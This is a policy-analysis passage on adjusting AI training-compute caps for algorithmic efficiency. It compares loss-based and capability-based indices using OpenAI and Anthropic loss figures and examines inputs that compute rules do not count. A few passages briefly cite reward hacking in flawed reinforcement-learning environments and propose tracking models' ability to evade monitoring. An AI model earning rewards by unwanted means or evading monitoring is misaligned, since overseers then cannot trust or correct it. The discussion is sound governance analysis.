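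Following the largest gain makes sense when each skill is dangerous by itself, but some harms require several skills together. As Epoch AI notes, an attacker must find a software weakness and then build an exploit for it. If the compute needed to train a model to find weaknesses had fallen only tenfold, a model would need 10^24 FLOP to reach the base-year level in both skills, and the skill that improved more slowly would determine the cap.

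A risk-centred basket can lower the cap more slowly than an equally weighted one. In the earlier example with a tenfold gain in coding and a twofold gain in chemistry, equal weights gave a cap of 2.2×10^24 FLOP. If the regulator considered chemistry more dangerous and gave it 80% of the weight, the cap would be 3.6×10^24 FLOP.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of basket affects measured progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures. Three showed an acceleration (the ECI, a mathematics index and a measure of how long a task AI can complete), but an index built from WeirdML did not. Epoch points out that those three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained their models intensively. WeirdML had only about a year of data from before the apparent change, so the difference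 could be partly chance.

For cyberattacks, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. This estimate does not show how much of the lead came from better methods and how much from a larger training run. Suppose effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year, fourfold from larger runs and threefold from better methods. Seven months of progress then multiplies effective compute by 4.3. If better methods accounted for the whole lead, a cyber index would put the example cap in year three at 8.7×10^22 FLOP instead of 3.7×10^23.

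The general ECI would probably miss such a lead, because its pool contains almost no cybersecurity tests. Epoch had to add 34 such tests to build the cyber version, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*. A regulator could not simply use Epoch's field-specific versions either, because Epoch scales them to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. They can reveal a sudden jump, but not whether one field has improved faster than the others over the long run.

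General baskets draw on more results, so one bad test distorts the index less. They may also register progress that leads to dangers nobody has thought of testing for, which a basket of known dangers would leave out. In a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities as loss falls, but does not know what they will be and says that developers may not be testing for them today.

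The regulator could calculate a general and a risk-centred index and apply whichever cap is lower. This would protect against both omissions but make the cap too strict on average, because the lower of two noisy estimates tends to be too low. If the correct caps were equal and each estimate had an independent error of about a factor of two, the lower one would typically be about a third below the correct value. To limit this, the regulator could use the risk-centred cap only when it falls below the general one by more than the margin of error.

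## How loss-based and capability-based indices have diverged

Whether a regulator bases the index on loss or on capability matters because better text prediction does not always bring correspondingly better test scores. Outsiders could not check this relationship for the leading models until November and December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' losses. At OpenAI, capabilities rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 while loss barely changed. In 2026 loss began to fall several times faster, but capabilities kept rising at about the same pace.

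### OpenAI's loss curve and the proposed limits

On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for each model's loss after pretraining, measured on a fixed set of held-out text from the company's own codebase. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reached 0.761 and an unreleased model reached 0.732, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

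Pachocki proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He favours loss because a single number covers many abilities, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning starts. He expects further transformative capabilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70.

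A limit of this kind applies to loss itself, so it needs no efficiency index. But like a loss-based index, it depends on the assumption that models with equal loss are about equally capable.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the trend two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. Other fits give an acceleration of 4 to 10 times. OpenAI would get from a loss of 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the faster rate, compared with almost a year and a half at the slower one.

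### Equal loss, unequal capability

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that it is a poor basis for a limit. As his main evidence, he pairs each model's loss with its score on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives some of the pairs that 凤凰网 reports.

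| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

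The losses are comparable only between models from the same company.

o1 and o3 are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. They predict text no better than GPT-4o, or hardly better, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. The three Claude Sonnet models also have nearly the same loss, but their scores rise by 10.5 points.

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss usually indicates its minimum capability but not its maximum.

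Anthropic has an interest in this argument and calculated the scores itself. It also tested Claude models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so comparisons between the two companies' models are unreliable. The pattern among OpenAI's models does not depend on Anthropic's testing, because their scores on Epoch AI's public index are nearly the same as the ones Anthropic calculated: 128.8 for GPT-4o, 142.7 for o1, 147.1 for o3 and 137.6 for GPT-4.5.

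### A faster fall in loss without faster capability growth

From GPT-4o to o3, OpenAI's models gained 22 AECI points in 11 months, or about 24 a year, while loss fell by 0.002. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, they gained 27 points in 19 months, or about 17 a year, while loss fell by 0.141. Capability therefore grew more slowly, on average, during the period when nearly all the improvement in loss occurred.

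This could not happen if capability depended on loss alone. Suppose capability q is a smooth function of loss L. Then q changes over time at the rate

dq/dt = q′(L) × dL/dt

Loss stays continuous when its trend breaks, so q′(L), the rate at which capability changes with loss, is the same just before and just after the break. If loss starts falling seven times faster, capability should start rising seven times faster. Rescaling the capability index would not remove the break, since any smooth rescaling multiplies the rates just before and just after it by the same number.

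The public index shows no sevenfold acceleration, which would have meant a rise of about 100 points a year. Its best score rose from 150.0 in August 2025 to 155.1 in December and 162.5 in June 2026, about 15 points a year in both intervals. However, these months are a weak test because much of the fall in loss came later. As Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had about the same loss as GPT-4.5.

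The METR Capability Index, from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), focuses on skills relevant to AI research. METR wrote on 5 December that neither this index nor Epoch's has a break matching the one in OpenAI's loss, according to a Swedish news report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

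The two indices diverge less for Anthropic than for OpenAI in 2026. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster that year, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had fallen more steadily before. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.017 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by about 0.025 a year from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5.2. The strongest evidence for a fast fall in loss without faster capability growth therefore comes from less than a year of data from OpenAI alone.

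### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the most obvious reason that capabilities rose while loss stayed the same, since developers measure loss before this stage. Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason at length does not lower its loss either.

Growth in Epoch AI's index sped up around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found that the index rose by 14 points per year after the first of these models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points per year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, a few months before those models, and estimated that growth had sped up by 90%.

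In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist has since argued that the acceleration happened separately at each company. On this account, progress roughly doubled in speed at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later. Epoch's scores roughly support the Anthropic date. Anthropic's top score rose by about 12 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, and by about 21 a year from then to Fable 5. But coding agents were also speeding up AI development by then, and the scores alone cannot separate their effect from that of reinforcement learning.

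Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of models' improvement loss does not capture. He measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, then fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from that loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. That is 52% of the overall rate of improvement among the best open-weight models, which was 13.3 points a year.

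The effect of that omission on a cap compounds each year. At the earlier conversion rate of 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in compute, a gain of 6.9 points a year is equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.9 each year. After three years, a cap adjusted only for loss would be 24 times too loose, with a range of 9 to 64 from the statistical interval alone. The true error could be smaller, because some of those gains probably took additional reinforcement-learning compute, which a cap on all training compute would count. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models, or to developers who could no longer lower loss and put all their effort into post-training.

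Reinforcement learning does not explain why capabilities failed to accelerate in 2026, because better pretraining should have added to whatever gains reinforcement learning was already bringing. Either some other source of progress slowed down or one of the measures is wrong.

### Use of extra output tokens

In METR's note of 5 December, Kinniment, Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that one source of progress, models' improving use of additional output tokens, might have slowed. Output tokens are the text a model writes while working on a task. A model that keeps making progress over a long answer can score much higher than one that doesn't, even if their base models predict text equally well. Both capability indices let models use output tokens flexibly, so they measure this skill as well as the quality of the base model.

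According to the note, the balance between better use of tokens and better base models has changed over time in OpenAI's models. Before 2026, most of the gains could have come from better use of tokens, and afterwards more could have come from better base models, with total growth about the same.

Suppose the index rises by 14 points a year both before and after the break, and lower loss contributed x of those points before it. Lower loss would then contribute 7.1x points a year after the break, which cannot exceed 14 unless models became worse at using tokens, so x was at most 2. If x was 1, lower loss now contributes about 7 points a year, and the contribution from better use of tokens has fallen from 13 to about 7. That is possible, but the contribution from better use of tokens would have had to halve just as pretraining sped up.

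METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports. Researchers could test it fairly simply by giving OpenAI's models from 2024 to 2026 the same tests with the same tight limit on output. If the hypothesis is right, scores under that limit should accelerate in 2026 as loss does.

### Delayed gains from pretraining

The break could also reflect OpenAI's earlier difficulties. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could apply all that research together and use the larger supply of chips it had built up in the meantime. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three to four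 months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would leave enough time for another one.

If this is right, 0.156 a year is the speed at which OpenAI caught up, and it may not last, though Pachocki thinks a similar wave of pretraining advances is conceivable as soon as 2027. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by about 0.04 a year on average. A regulator who adjusted the cap every year would have seen almost no progress for two years and then a jump, while one who adjusted it once at the end would have seen only the average.

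Anthropic's steadier curve supports the idea that the sharp break was specific to OpenAI. The explanation accounts for the flat loss before 2026 and the steep fall after, but an equally steady trend in capability scores on both sides of the break would still be a coincidence. gw does not claim to know that the explanation is true, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat.

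### Measurement error

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, especially as OpenAI has so little held-out text. One worry is that the text is code. Developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so the models' loss may have fallen faster on code than on other writing.

Ivanov calculated loss separately on web text, code and miscellaneous writing, all more recent than the models' training data. The three losses correlated strongly, and the estimate of progress at fixed loss hardly changed. That makes it less likely that code alone produced the break, but he did not have access to OpenAI's models or codebase.

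OpenAI also changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the loss figures may not be adjusted for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, loss per token goes up, which could have hidden some real improvement in 2024. The change would not explain a break in 2026, or the equal losses of GPT-4o and o1 if both use the new tokenizer.

The capability indices might also have missed an acceleration. Pachocki associates a loss of about 0.76 with the first groundbreaking results in mathematics, and tests written for weaker models may not measure gains at that level. Epoch's 90% interval is 3.2 points wide for o3 and 6.4 for Fable 5, so the index has become less precise for the most capable models. A moderate acceleration could therefore go undetected, but an increase from 14 to 100 points a year would still have been noticeable within a few months.

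### From a loss curve to an efficiency index

None of these curves is an efficiency index yet. A cap should fall only when a developer finds better methods, but loss also falls when the developer uses the same methods with more compute.

Suppose an older model reached loss L₀ with compute C₀ and a newer one reached L₁ with C₁. If loss above a floor E shrinks with compute at exponent α, the gain in efficiency is

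A = [(L₀ − E)/(L₁ − E)]^(1/α) × C₀/C₁

The first factor is the growth in effective compute, and the second removes the growth in training compute. GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra have losses of 0.904 and 0.761. With an assumed exponent of 0.1, effective compute grew 15-fold between them if the loss floor is 0.3 and 79-fold if it is 0.5. If the newer run used ten times the compute, A would be 1.5 or 7.9, and the example cap would fall from 10^25 FLOP to 6.7×10^24 or 1.3×10^24. Calculating A requires the floor, the exponent and the growth in training compute, but the published curve gives only losses and release dates, so the values used here for those three inputs are invented.

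Compute did not grow steadily along OpenAI's curve. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. GPT-5 scores about 12 points higher on the public index, equivalent to a 6.7-fold increase in effective compute. Because it also used less compute, a capability-based comparison puts the efficiency gain above 6.7-fold. But GPT-5's loss was probably higher than GPT-4.5's, since Mowshowitz finds little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a loss-based comparison would show no clear gain. Neither comparison estimates overall progress well, because GPT-4.5 was not the most efficient model of its time; o1 had already scored higher in December 2024.

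Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less, 凤凰网 reports. An upper limit on a newer model's compute gives a lower limit on A. For example, if an older Claude model took 2×10^25 FLOP, compute grew at most fivefold, and A is at least a fifth of the growth in effective compute. Kaplan says that better algorithms now dominate growth in capabilities, but outsiders cannot calculate by how much from these figures.

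To turn a loss curve into an index, a regulator would need the training compute of every model on the curve and their losses on the same text, corrected for tokenizers. To estimate the floor and the exponent, it would also need several models trained with one recipe at different sizes. A more direct method requires neither estimate. OpenAI could train a model with its 2026 recipe until the loss reached 0.904 and report the compute used. Dividing GPT-4o's compute by that figure would give the gain at GPT-4o's performance. For a capability-based index, the developer would also have to report the compute used in post-training.

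### Which index would have lowered the cap faster

The regulator can compare the two indices without knowing how much compute it took to train the models. Each index divides its own measure of growth in effective compute by growth in training compute. If both count the same operations, the divisor is the same and cancels out of the comparison.

The table compares two years, one at each of METR's two rates. Loss falls from 0.900 to 0.878 in the first year and from 0.878 to 0.722 in the second. The capability rows use 14 ECI points for each year and the two conversion rates from the discussion of the basket. Each cap starts each year at 10^25 FLOP, and training compute stays constant.

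| Index | Growth in effective compute, slow year | Example cap (FLOP) | Growth in effective compute, fast year | Example cap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, floor 0.3, exponent 0.1 | 1.5 | 6.9×10^24 | 23 | 4.3×10^23 |
| Loss, floor 0.5, exponent 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.7×10^24 | 205 | 4.9×10^22 |
| Loss, floor 0.3, exponent 0.2 | 1.2 | 8.3×10^24 | 4.8 | 2.1×10^24 |
| Loss, floor 0.5, exponent 0.2 | 1.3 | 7.5×10^24 | 14 | 7.0×10^23 |
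| Capability, 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase | 8.6 | 1.2×10^24 | 8.6 | 1.2×10^24 |
| Capability, 4.5 points per 2.7-fold increase | 22 | 4.5×10^23 | 22 | 4.5×10^23 |

Between September 2024 and early 2026, the capability-based index would almost certainly have lowered the cap faster. The loss floor must be below 0.732, because one of OpenAI's models has reached that loss. Even with a floor of 0.732 and an exponent of 0.1, effective compute grows only 4.1-fold in a slow year, less than half the lower capability-based figure. Before September 2024 the difference was smaller, because capabilities were rising by only about 6 points a year.

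Since February 2026 the loss-based index has probably risen faster than the capability-based one at OpenAI, but the evidence is much weaker. At 6.5 points per 2.7-fold increase, three of the four loss-based caps are lower than the capability-based cap. At 4.5 points, only the cap with a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.1 is clearly lower. OpenAI could narrow the range by publishing a scaling curve for the same held-out code.

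The fast fall in loss has probably not made up for the slow years. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 30 points above GPT-4o on the public index, which implies that effective compute grew roughly 100-fold if every 6.5 points represent a 2.7-fold increase. Measured by loss, with an exponent of 0.1 and the same two floors, it grew only 15- to 79-fold, even when measured up to November. A regulator who set a cap in May 2024 and adjusted it by loss would therefore probably still have a looser cap than one who adjusted it by capabilities, although with a floor of 0.6 the loss-adjusted cap would be tighter.

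## Shifts to inputs the cap does not count

The comparison of loss-based and capability-based indices assumed that both divide by the same count of training operations. Once a cap binds, developers have a reason to rely more on inputs that this count excludes, much as shoppers buy more chicken when beef becomes expensive. The index will either record the shift as better methods or miss its effect, depending on how the regulator measures progress.

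### Beef, chicken and discount stores

The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996), a report to the US Senate Finance Committee, illustrates substitution bias with a household that buys only beef and chicken.

| | Price per pound, period 1 | Pounds bought | Price per pound, period 2 | Pounds bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beef | $1.00 | 1 | $1.60 | 0.8 |
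| Chicken | $1.00 | 1 | $0.80 | 2 |

The original basket cost $2.00 and would now cost $2.40, so a fixed-basket index rises by 20%. The new basket costs $2.88 and would have cost $2.80 at the old prices, a rise of 3%. The first figure is too high and the second too low because the household switches from beef to chicken. Fisher's formula gives a rise of 11%.

The Commission estimated that the US consumer price index would overstate the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6. Before 1996 the error had been about 1.3 points. These totals also include errors from improved products, new products that entered the index late and shoppers' moves to cheaper stores. Because Congress had tied pensions and tax brackets to the index, an error of 1.1 points a year would have added about $148 billion to the federal deficit in 2006.

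Shoppers' move to cheaper stores is the closest parallel to a compute cap. When shoppers left a supermarket for a discount store, the Bureau of Labor Statistics ignored the lower price because it assumed the difference reflected worse service. The Commission thought this missed real savings, but it warned against counting the whole difference as a fall in price, because some of it does reflect service. Similarly, a developer who needs less counted compute may have found a better method, or may be getting part of what the model needs from inputs the cap does not count.

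### What compute rules leave out

A 2025 essay by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind lists inputs that compute caps do not count. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of a model's training compute, so a rule that counted mainly pretraining missed little of the total. The usual rule now adds up the operations used in pretraining and post-training. Reinforcement learning therefore counts under a cap on all training compute, but not under a cap on pretraining alone.

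The essay estimates that OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra training compute, although OpenAI has not confirmed the base model or the amount. With this training and more reasoning at the time of use, the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics contest after reinforcement learning that took a fifth as much compute as pretraining. A developer who gets more from the same counted operations in this way has become more efficient if the cap counts reinforcement learning, but otherwise part of the gain comes from extra compute that the cap leaves out.

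Distillation can produce an even larger false gain. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. If a regulator treated the two models as equally capable and counted only DistilBERT's training operations, the efficiency index would rise to 33 and the example cap would fall to 3×10^23 FLOP. But DistilBERT depends on BERT, and training both took at least 103% of BERT's training compute, plus the operations BERT needed to produce the outputs DistilBERT imitated.

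Developers also train models on synthetic data, which is text that other models have written. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which the essay calls an extreme case. The EU AI Act counts this compute, but a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did not. Epoch AI also leaves it out of its compute estimates, so the efficiency rates that researchers derive from those estimates include some of the benefit of synthetic data.

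Compute rules also leave out reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers may generate millions of answers to train a reward model. After release, web search, coding tools and longer reasoning can improve results without further training.

Writers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind note that regulators could deal with better pretraining algorithms simply by updating the threshold. They doubt this is enough when the training process itself is changing, because nobody knows how much each kind of compute adds to capability or how the kinds interact.

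### The growth-accounting residual

In growth accounting, economists measure growth in total factor productivity by subtracting the contributions of inputs from the growth of output. Growth in any input they don't count therefore looks like better technology, as it does in the regressions on published models.

For AI training, let C be the counted compute and E the compute that base-year methods would have needed for the same capability. Let U be the factor by which uncounted inputs have raised E since the base year. Then

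E = A × U × C

ln A = ln E − ln C − ln U

Suppose developers in year three can reach the base-year capability with 3.7×10^23 counted FLOP, a 27-fold reduction from 10^25. If uncounted inputs account for a factor of 3 (U = 3), better methods account for 27/3, or 9, and the cap should be 10^25/9, or 1.1×10^24 FLOP. A capability-based index that divides by counted compute alone sets U to 1, which treats the whole reduction as the result of better methods and lowers the cap to 3.7×10^23 FLOP.

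A loss-based index tends to err in the opposite direction. Suppose better pretraining and better reinforcement learning each contribute a threefold gain to the ninefold total. Pretraining loss reflects only the gain from pretraining, so the index is 3. The table shows how much base-year compute a developer would have needed to match a run at each cap.

| Index | A | Example cap (FLOP) | Base-year equivalent without extra uncounted inputs | Base-year equivalent with them |
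|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-based | 3 | 3.3×10^24 | 3×10^25 | 9×10^25 |
| Corrected for uncounted inputs | 9 | 1.1×10^24 | 10^25 | 3×10^25 |
| Capability-based, counted compute only | 27 | 3.7×10^23 | 3.3×10^24 | 10^25 |

The loss-based cap is too high whether or not a developer uses more of the uncounted inputs than in the base year. The capability-based cap holds a developer who uses more of them to exactly the original limit, but it is three times too low for one who does not.

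A regulator who cares only about the most capable model anyone can build might therefore prefer the lowest cap. That cap would disadvantage developers without access to a strong teacher model. It could also start a cycle in which each cut pushes developers further towards uncounted inputs, the index records the resulting gains as efficiency, and the regulator cuts the cap again. The corrected cap avoids this cycle, but it holds capability steady only if the regulator also counts or limits the other inputs.

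The direction of the error also depends on where an input enters training. If distillation or synthetic data improves pretraining, it can lower the loss. A loss-based index would then count the improvement as efficiency, as a capability-based index would.

### Would limiting pretraining favour a riskier path?

According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan expects companies to put more into reinforcement learning if only pretraining loss is limited, and he thinks this may carry a greater risk of AI behaving in ways people did not intend. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its results, so a badly designed task can teach it to earn the reward by unwanted means. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

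*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's objections, that developers could spend the time under a limit looking for better training methods.

The incidents support Kaplan's claim that reinforcement learning can go wrong. They do not show whether a given gain in capability is more dangerous when it comes from reinforcement learning than from pretraining, and his argument depends on that comparison. His argument also applies less to a cap on all training compute, because reinforcement learning would then count toward the same limit as pretraining. Such a cap would instead favour distillation, reward models and inference compute.

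Two days before Kaplan's post, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, answered a milder version of the objection, which Pachocki himself had raised. They argued that a loss limit that does not cover post-training is incomplete, but harmful only if it crowds out better measures. They thought this harm was unlikely to outweigh the value of a first shared standard, to which developers could later add limits on post-training.

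Their reply does not address Kaplan's claim that the limit would push developers towards something worse. They concede that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

Ivanov finds that about half of the improvement in open-weight models happened at fixed loss. If the same is true of the leading closed models, he estimates that a loss limit could at most halve the speed of progress, which he considers better than doing nothing. The slowdown would be smaller if developers moved chips and staff from pretraining to reinforcement learning and progress there sped up, which is the response Kaplan predicts.

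### Research experiments under a cap

A cap on the size of one training run does not count the many smaller runs in which researchers test ideas. A developer can use the chips it would have used for one very large run on these experiments instead. The experiments produce better training methods, so any resulting gain belongs in the efficiency index, and the regulator should lower the cap to offset it. The regulator therefore needs to know whether a cap would slow such gains.

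In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett of MIRI catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he estimated how many operations the original paper's experiments used and how fast the hardware was. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4×10^19 FLOP in total, less than 1/9,000 of the example cap in year three.

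Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, typically because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations. Some still needed a lot of hardware for testing. ZeRO, for example, a technique for spreading training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

Barnett then counted how many innovations would have been possible under a limit on all the operations a researcher or company may use in a given period, which is much stricter than a cap on a single model. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would limiting each developer to the capacity of eight H100 chips.

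Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the operations required grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 3.4. If that continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks limits around that level might slow progress. But a developer could stay under a cap of 10^24 FLOP per model and still use 10^24 FLOP for research by dividing it among many small runs.

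The study's limitations could bias its results in different directions. It includes only published experiments, so it leaves out failed attempts and much of the larger-scale testing. But researchers short of compute would probably run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. The study also excludes post-training and the private methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

Barnett's count gives every innovation equal weight, so it does not show how much efficiency would be lost without the half that a strict limit rules out. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction suggests that a few innovations account for most of the gains. If so, the loss could be much larger or smaller than half. The transformer, which brought the largest gain in that reconstruction, took little compute to develop.

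Larsen and colleagues worry about methods that developers discover under a limit but cannot fully use. Other developers could steal them, or a company could apply them all at once if the limit were relaxed or the company decided to break it. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better pretraining methods as well as the largest training runs.

### Counting more inputs

The simplest remedy is to widen the count to include the compute used for teacher models, synthetic data and reward models. The regulator would then have to recalculate the original limit on the same basis. If a typical base-year run at the 10^25 FLOP cap also used 2×10^24 uncounted FLOP, the original limit becomes 1.2×10^25 FLOP. If efficiency has risen ninefold by year three, the cap for that year is 1.3×10^24 FLOP. A regulator who widened the count but kept the old limit as the starting figure would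 set the year-three cap at 1.1×10^24 FLOP, about 17% too low.

If several student models share one teacher, a rule that divides the teacher's operations among them would let a developer reduce each student's share by training more students. Adding all of the teacher's operations to every student's total counts the same operations repeatedly, but it fits a safety cap better because each student can draw on everything the teacher learned.

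The teacher's age also matters. Suppose a developer trained a teacher in the base year with 9×10^24 FLOP. By year three, efficiency has risen ninefold, so current methods could produce the same teacher with 10^24 FLOP. The regulator should add this smaller figure to the student's own operations, because adding the original one would put the student far over the cap of 1.1×10^24 FLOP. A student that used another 10^23 FLOP would then be just within the cap.

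A developer can count its own operations, but it is sometimes unclear which model's training they belong to. The Chinese model Kimi K2 learned partly in environments that other models had generated, including the tasks and the criteria for grading them. Developers also use models to filter and rewrite human text. A cap on everything an organisation computes in a given period, like the limits in Barnett's study, would avoid having to assign each operation to a model and would also cover research experiments. But it would not count the compute used to train teacher models elsewhere, and the regulator would have to separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers.

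Public reporting would help with this. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from Anthropic, proposes tracking how AI developers allocate their compute and gives figures for Anthropic's own allocation.

### Weighting the inputs in one index

Even a complete count treats every operation as equally useful, which the gains from reasoning training contradict. A multi-input index would give each input its own weight. If an input grows k-fold and a 1% increase in it raises effective compute by β%, its contribution is

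U = k^β

Suppose computation at the time of use grows ninefold. With β = 0.5, U is 3 and the cap is 1.1×10^24 FLOP, as before. The cap would be 7.2×10^23 FLOP if β were 0.3 and 1.7×10^24 FLOP if β were 0.7. The regulator would need a good estimate of β for every input, and interactions between inputs could change those estimates.

In growth accounting, economists often take such weights from each input's share of costs. This works when companies can choose their inputs freely, but a binding cap prevents that. Developers would spend more on uncounted inputs because they could not buy more counted compute, so cost shares would overstate β. The regulator would then overestimate U, underestimate the gain in efficiency and leave the cap too high.

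Controlled experiments would be more reliable. The regulator could have a developer train two models with the same counted compute, one with a teacher and one without, and then find out how much more compute the model without a teacher would need to match the other.

### Separate caps

With separate caps on pretraining, reinforcement learning and other inputs, the regulator would not need to know how much of one input replaces another. Separate caps would also address Kaplan's concern, because a developer at the pretraining limit could expand reinforcement learning only up to the cap on that input.

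But each cap would need its own efficiency index, and researchers know much less about efficiency gains in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. The caps would also fix the mix of inputs. With limits of 9×10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 10^24 for reinforcement learning, a developer who wanted less reinforcement learning could not use the spare allowance for pretraining, even if the result would be safer. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Limits based on one year's mix could therefore soon be badly out of date.

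According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan proposes tracking loss alongside a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He would do this instead of setting a separate limit for each type of compute, and would combine it with a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that companies wait for a period after training a new frontier model before using it to develop stronger ones. Measuring overall capability would reveal gains from reinforcement learning that loss misses, but not whether they came from better methods or more inputs, so a regulator would still need to count inputs to recalibrate a compute cap.

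Widening the count is probably the best starting point for operations that developers use before release, since it requires records that developers can keep and no estimates of β. A separate cap on reinforcement learning makes sense if further evidence supports Kaplan's view that it is riskier. Neither approach works well for computation at the time of use, which depends on the user and has no fixed total when training ends. The regulator can control for that computation in the efficiency index by testing new models with the same tools and output limits as base-year models. It would also need to test them without those restrictions to see what users can do with them.

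## Adjusting for new architectures and training methods

Even with a complete count of inputs, a regulator has to compare models trained in quite different ways. Statistical offices have a similar problem when a shop replaces a laptop with a better, more expensive one. They have to decide how much of the extra price pays for the improvement and how much is inflation.

### Matching and overlapping products

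Statistical offices mostly use the matched-model method. A price collector notes an item's brand, size and other features, then records the price of the identical item each month. This works until the shop stops selling the item. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change* warns that the sample also ages. Collectors keep following old items, which shops may be clearing at unusual prices, and new models enter only as replacements.

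With the overlap method, the office prices the old and new items while both are on sale. Suppose the old laptop costs $1,000 and the new one $1,200. The office treats the $200 difference as the value of the better quality and tracks only the new laptop's price from then on. If that price later drops to $1,080, the index falls by 10%. But if the new laptop was worth two old ones to buyers, they were already getting $2,000 worth of computer for $1,200, and the index misses that 40% saving.

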